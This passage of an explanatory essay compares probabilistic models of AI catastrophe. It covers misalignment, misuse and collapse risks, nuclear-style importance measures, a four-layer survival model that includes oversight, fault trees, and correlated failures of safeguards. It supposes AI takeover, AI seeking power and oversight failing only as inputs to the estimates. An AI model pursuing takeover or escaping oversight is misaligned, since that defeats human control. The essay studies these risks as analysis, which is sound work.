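The percentages in the last column don't depend on s, so two people can agree on them even if they disagree about how likely the shared premises are. But the percentages do depend on how large r₁ is compared with the other two risks. Removing r₁ would cut the total by 82% if r₁ were 50%, but by only 8% if it were 1%.

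Solving one problem may also do little to lower a very pessimistic person's estimate of the total risk. If r₁ were 90% and the other two were 50% each, removing r₁ would cut the total by 23%, because misuse or collapse would probably cause a catastrophe anyway.

### Two complications

Abrupt collapse doesn't need a large jump in capability, since societies can come to depend on mediocre AI. Suppose that collapse has a 2% chance of happening even if the shared premises are false. The total is then

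(0.4 × 0.188) + (0.6 × 0.02) = 8.7%

Halving s now reduces the total to 5.4%, a cut of about 39% rather than 50%. Even completely refuting the shared premises would leave a risk of 2%. An objection that weakens every argument may therefore still leave part of the risk unchanged.

Better alignment can also increase another risk, because obedient AI is more useful to terrorists and dictators. Suppose it halves r₁ to 5% but raises r₂ from 5% to 8%. In the original model, the total falls to 6.8%, a reduction of about 10% instead of 24%. If r₂ rose to 10%, the benefit would disappear.

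The total risk falls further if developers teach AI to refuse harmful orders as well as to behave well on its own. If r₁ fell to 5% and r₂ to 4%, the total would fall by 29%. Anyone who offers alignment as an answer to AI risk should therefore say how they expect it to affect misuse.

### Which input matters most?

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they decide which of a reactor's many parts to improve. They use importance measures, which compare how much each part contributes to the risk of the whole system. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), define two of these:

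- Risk reduction worth is based on how much lower the risk would be if a part worked perfectly. It helps engineers choose what to improve.
- Risk achievement worth is based on how much higher the risk would be if the part failed. It helps them choose what to keep reliable.

A further measure, Birnbaum importance, is the rate at which the probability of disaster changes as the probability of one failure changes. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) writes it as a derivative:

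B = ∂P(disaster) ÷ ∂P(failure)

We can apply all three ideas to the original model, where the total risk is 7.5%.

| Input | Total if the input were 0% | Total if the input were 100% | Effect of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0% | 19% | 0.19 points |
| r₁ (misalignment) | 3.9% | 40% | 0.36 points |
| r₂ (misuse) | 5.8% | 40% | 0.34 points |
| r₃ (collapse) | 5.8% | 40% | 0.34 points |

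Reducing the shared premises to zero would lower the total risk more than reducing any other input to zero, but lowering them by one percentage point would have the smallest effect. Halving s lowers it by 20 points, while halving r₁ lowers it by only five. An objection that takes five points off s reduces the total by 0.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the same reduction in r₁. A weak objection to the shared premises can therefore reduce the total less than a strong objection to one argument.

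According to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, different measures give different insights. Engineers commonly use the Fussell-Vesely measure, which is the share of the risk to which a failure contributes. For misalignment it is 53%, slightly more than the 48% of the risk that removing r₁ would eliminate. The difference comes from futures in which misalignment would cause a catastrophe and so would misuse or collapse.

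These measures can mislead if two risks have a common cause. "Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems" gives an example in which traffic density distorts the apparent importance of a blocked view. Similarly, if we learned that AI was bad at long-term planning, we would lower our estimates of both takeover and misuse, because a weak planner is less useful to a terrorist. If developers instead trained a capable planner not to seek power, the risk of takeover would fall, but the risk of misuse might not. So the same drop in r₁ can lower the total risk by different amounts, depending on whether we learned that AI was less dangerous or developers made it less dangerous.

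### A model with four layers

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk from the other direction, by asking what could save humanity. They imagine four layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
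3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI doesn't destroy humanity because its goals prevent it from doing so.
4. Oversight: people reliably detect and disable AI systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if any one layer works. The paper calculates the probability of destruction by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that all earlier layers have failed. It compares this to tossing up to four coins and stopping at the first head, since humanity needs only one.

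| Chance that each layer works, in order | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

"Destruction" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a future in which AI governs but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

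Moderate disagreements about each layer lead to enormous disagreements about the total. The pessimist in the bottom row thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the optimist in the top row does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that ratio to survival. The optimist thinks survival is only about three times as likely as the pessimist does, because the pessimist still gives it a 34% chance.

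They argue that a probability of destruction below 5% is hard to justify. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, there is at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. Alignment or oversight must then work more than 75% of the time to keep the total below 5%. The arithmetic is right, but someone who is 96% sure of a plateau can reject the 80% limit and stay below 5% without any confidence in alignment or oversight.

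### Which layers would stop misuse?

The four-layer model has the same structure as the formula with only one catastrophe. The chance that both plateaus fail is s, and the chance that alignment and oversight then both fail is r₁. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, s and r₁ are each 25%, and 0.25 × 0.25 gives the same 6.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues define a technical plateau broadly, so that it rules out AI powerful enough to destroy humanity by itself or in the hands of terrorists, but they define the later layers more narrowly.

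| Layer | Would it stop misuse? |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Yes, by definition |
| Cultural plateau | Yes, if the ban comes before AI reaches the level that an attacker or would-be ruler needs |
| Alignment | Only if AI refuses harmful orders, since an obedient system needs no destructive goal of its own |
| Oversight | Not as defined, because the dangerous goal belongs to the user; monitoring might catch a terrorist, but a ruler may control the monitors |

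Suppose that, once both plateaus have failed, misuse has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe whether or not AI is aligned. The total becomes

0.25 × [1 − (0.75 × 0.95)] = 7.2%

This total is only slightly higher than 6.25%. But perfect alignment would now reduce it to 1.25% instead of zero, because alignment wouldn't prevent misuse. If misuse had a 20% chance, 5% would remain.

In a footnote to the preprint, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if weak AI gives a little help to an already powerful terrorist group, we might say that something other than AI destroyed humanity. They think the label makes little difference, since their model can include other causes. But it matters when judging an objection, which might appear to remove nearly all the risk from AI only because the calculation counted terrorism as a separate cause.

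Vredenburgh argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that including risks that build up gradually would require a more complicated model. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that the model can already handle these risks. If fairly weak AI drove humanity extinct over hundreds of years, they wouldn't count this as a technical plateau, because the AI was powerful enough to cause extinction eventually. This keeps the model consistent but makes a plateau harder to achieve, since AI could stop improving tomorrow and still not have reached one if it were already powerful enough to cause extinction eventually.

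### Estimates that are too high or too low

Dung (2025) points out in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that the four-layer method tends to overestimate the risk because it may leave out ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AI systems might exist at once, and the aligned ones might restrain the others. The more traditional method, which multiplies the probabilities of the premises in an argument for catastrophe, tends to underestimate the risk because catastrophe could also happen in ways the argument doesn't cover. Dung recommends treating the first result as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound.

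Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this and are happy to add Dung's example as a fifth survival story. But they doubt that their estimate is much too high, since they think they have covered most of the plausible ways to survive.

Their reply also mentions a catastrophe the model leaves out, in which the United States and China fight a nuclear war over the race to build AI without ever building anything extremely powerful. The model's result is therefore an upper bound only on the risk from the kinds of catastrophe it includes. The total risk from AI could be higher, as it was when we added a 2% chance of collapse outside the shared premises.

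*The Economics of p(doom)* shows that a model can contain several paths to catastrophe and still cover only one argument. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the probability of doom as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The terms p₃ and p₄ represent two ways in which AI that has taken over could fail to be both well aligned and open to correction. The expression equals p₁p₂ × [1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)], which has the same form as the formula for s and the three risks. Halving p₁ halves the total. But both of these failures involve takeover, so we can't use the calculation to estimate how much misuse risk would remain if takeover were impossible.

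### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a disaster and works down to the events that could combine to cause it. Events joined by an AND gate must all happen, while any one of the events joined by an OR gate is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of the method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors.

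Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied it to AI in a paper that later appeared in a journal. Their tree has six conditions that must all hold:

- AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself.
- Humans create an AI that can start this process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
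- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities to these conditions because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. The tree also covers only one version of AI takeover, so showing that any of the six conditions is false would rule out that version but not misuse or gradual disempowerment.

They were unsure whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate in one part of the tree. Developers could build safety measures into an AI before it starts to improve itself, or they could correct it while it does so. Suppose each safeguard has an independent 10% chance of failing. If either is enough by itself, catastrophe requires both to fail, and the chance of that is 1%. If both are necessary, one failure is enough, and the chance rises to 19%. Uncertainty about how the safeguards fit together can therefore matter more than uncertainty about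 how reliable each one is.

### When one event defeats several safeguards

Multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails gives the chance that they all fail only if the failures are independent. Engineers therefore look for common-cause failures, in which one event causes several faults. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015), which describes software for this kind of analysis, gives the example of a burst aircraft engine whose debris damages several components.

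Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether AI safety techniques have the same weakness. They imagine ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. Only one has to work to keep people safe. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, and the other nine techniques add no protection.

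Even a rare event can remove most of the benefit if it defeats all ten techniques. A 1% chance of such an event makes the total chance of failure at least 1%, which is 100 million times the estimate for independent failures.

Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses. A sudden or extreme jump in capability could make several fail together, since a technique may work only up to a certain level of capability. Companies may also be unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable model. A technique with an unusual weakness may therefore be worth more than a slightly more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances as all the others.

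Correlation between catastrophes lowers the total risk because it concentrates them in fewer futures, whereas correlation between safeguards raises it because they fail together. In the original model, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are 10%, 5% and 5%. If misuse and collapse would cause a catastrophe only in futures where misalignment also caused one, the total risk would be 0.4 × 10%, or 4%. If no two of the catastrophes could happen in the same future, it would be 0.4 × 20%, or 8%. The 7.5% estimate, which assumes independence, is near the top of this range.

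### Counting a shared premise more than once

The three catastrophe risks depend on shared premises, so they can't be combined as if they were independent. In the original model, the separate risks are 4%, 2% and 2%, and the total risk is 7.5%. Treating the risks as independent gives 7.8%, because it treats the shared premises as three separate events that could each turn out true or false.

The error is small here, but larger numbers can produce an impossible total. If s is 40% and the other inputs are 80%, 50% and 50%, the correct total is 38%. Combining the separate risks as if they were independent gives 56%, but a catastrophe that requires the shared premises can't be more likely than the premises themselves, which is 40%.

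Optimists can make a similar mistake. Someone who shows that AI is half as likely to become dangerously capable as previously thought has halved the estimate of total risk. They can't halve it again for misuse and again for collapse, because that would count the same evidence three times.

### Mistakes in multiplying premises

Long arguments tend to produce small probabilities. If ten steps each have an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 11%. If the steps are perfectly correlated, that chance is 80%.

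*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of a long series of conditions and gets 0.4%. When conditions are closely correlated, it advises keeping the probability of the least likely one and setting the others to 100%. For example, if progress in making robot bodies and progress in making chips always went together, we would count only the less likely of the two. This works for conditions that are almost the same event, but most premises about AI are only partly correlated, so we have to estimate how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true.

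Critics say people tend to underestimate how likely an argument's conclusion is when it has many premises, and call this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith accepts that people may struggle to imagine that earlier premises have come true, and may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Each extra premise then lowers the total probability, even if it adds no real doubt. His draft put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised this to more than 10%.

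In the forum discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith gave a range of 0.1% to 40% and said he held the numbers very lightly. He also rewrote the argument with fewer premises to see how much their number mattered. Another participant observed that people can overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it. Someone who lists many paths to catastrophe, none of them very unlikely, may conclude too easily that one of them will happen.

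Cappelen and colleagues use the analogy of being stranded on an island where either of two companies might send a boat. To calculate your chance of rescue, you need to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first one doesn't. Suppose each company has a 50% chance of sending one. If the companies are independent, there is a 25% chance that nobody comes. But if boats usually stay in harbour because of storms, the second company might have an 80% chance of failing whenever the first one fails, which makes the chance that nobody comes 40%.

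Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that alignment and oversight are connected in this way. The best way to supervise powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of oversight's 50% chance of success comes from such methods, only a 25% chance remains once alignment has failed. The probability of destruction then rises from 6.25% to 9.4%, an increase of half, though Grossi describes it as roughly a third. When he also separates out oversight methods that depend on a ban, the probability rises to 10.4%.

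His exact numbers depend on treating several unknown possibilities as equally likely, which he admits is controversial. They also aren't evidence of an error in the four-layer formula, because Cappelen and colleagues already define each probability on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. But people could misapply the formula by entering 50% for oversight while still imagining a world in which alignment has worked.

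Grossi also argues that a failed layer can damage the next one. If governments tried to ban powerful AI, research might lose its funding. Someone might then build it anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself, and people would have only outdated methods of controlling it. A ban could still be worth attempting, but estimates of the chance that oversight works afterwards should account for how the attempt affected safety research.

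### How much confidence to place in the result

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, say that most current models of AI risk assume their inputs are independent and that this is "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at avoiding detection. But including every connection is difficult because five inputs have ten possible pairs and ten inputs have 45, so a more detailed risk model may simply require more guesses.

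Adding a fifth layer for unknown ways to survive, which Grossi considers, doesn't solve the problem. If the layer has a 50% chance of working, the probability of destruction falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of working, the probability falls to 0.4%. We have no evidence about how many ways there are, so we have no good reason to prefer either figure.

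Jackson and colleagues recommend building several imperfect models and comparing them. Two models may give different totals for the risk, but if the same one of three interventions helps most in both, that may be enough to choose it. The same approach works for objections. If refuting the shared premises lowers the total risk more than refuting the misalignment argument does across a wide range of plausible inputs, we can rely on that ranking without trusting any particular total. If the ranking keeps changing, we should find out which input changes it and look for better evidence about that input.
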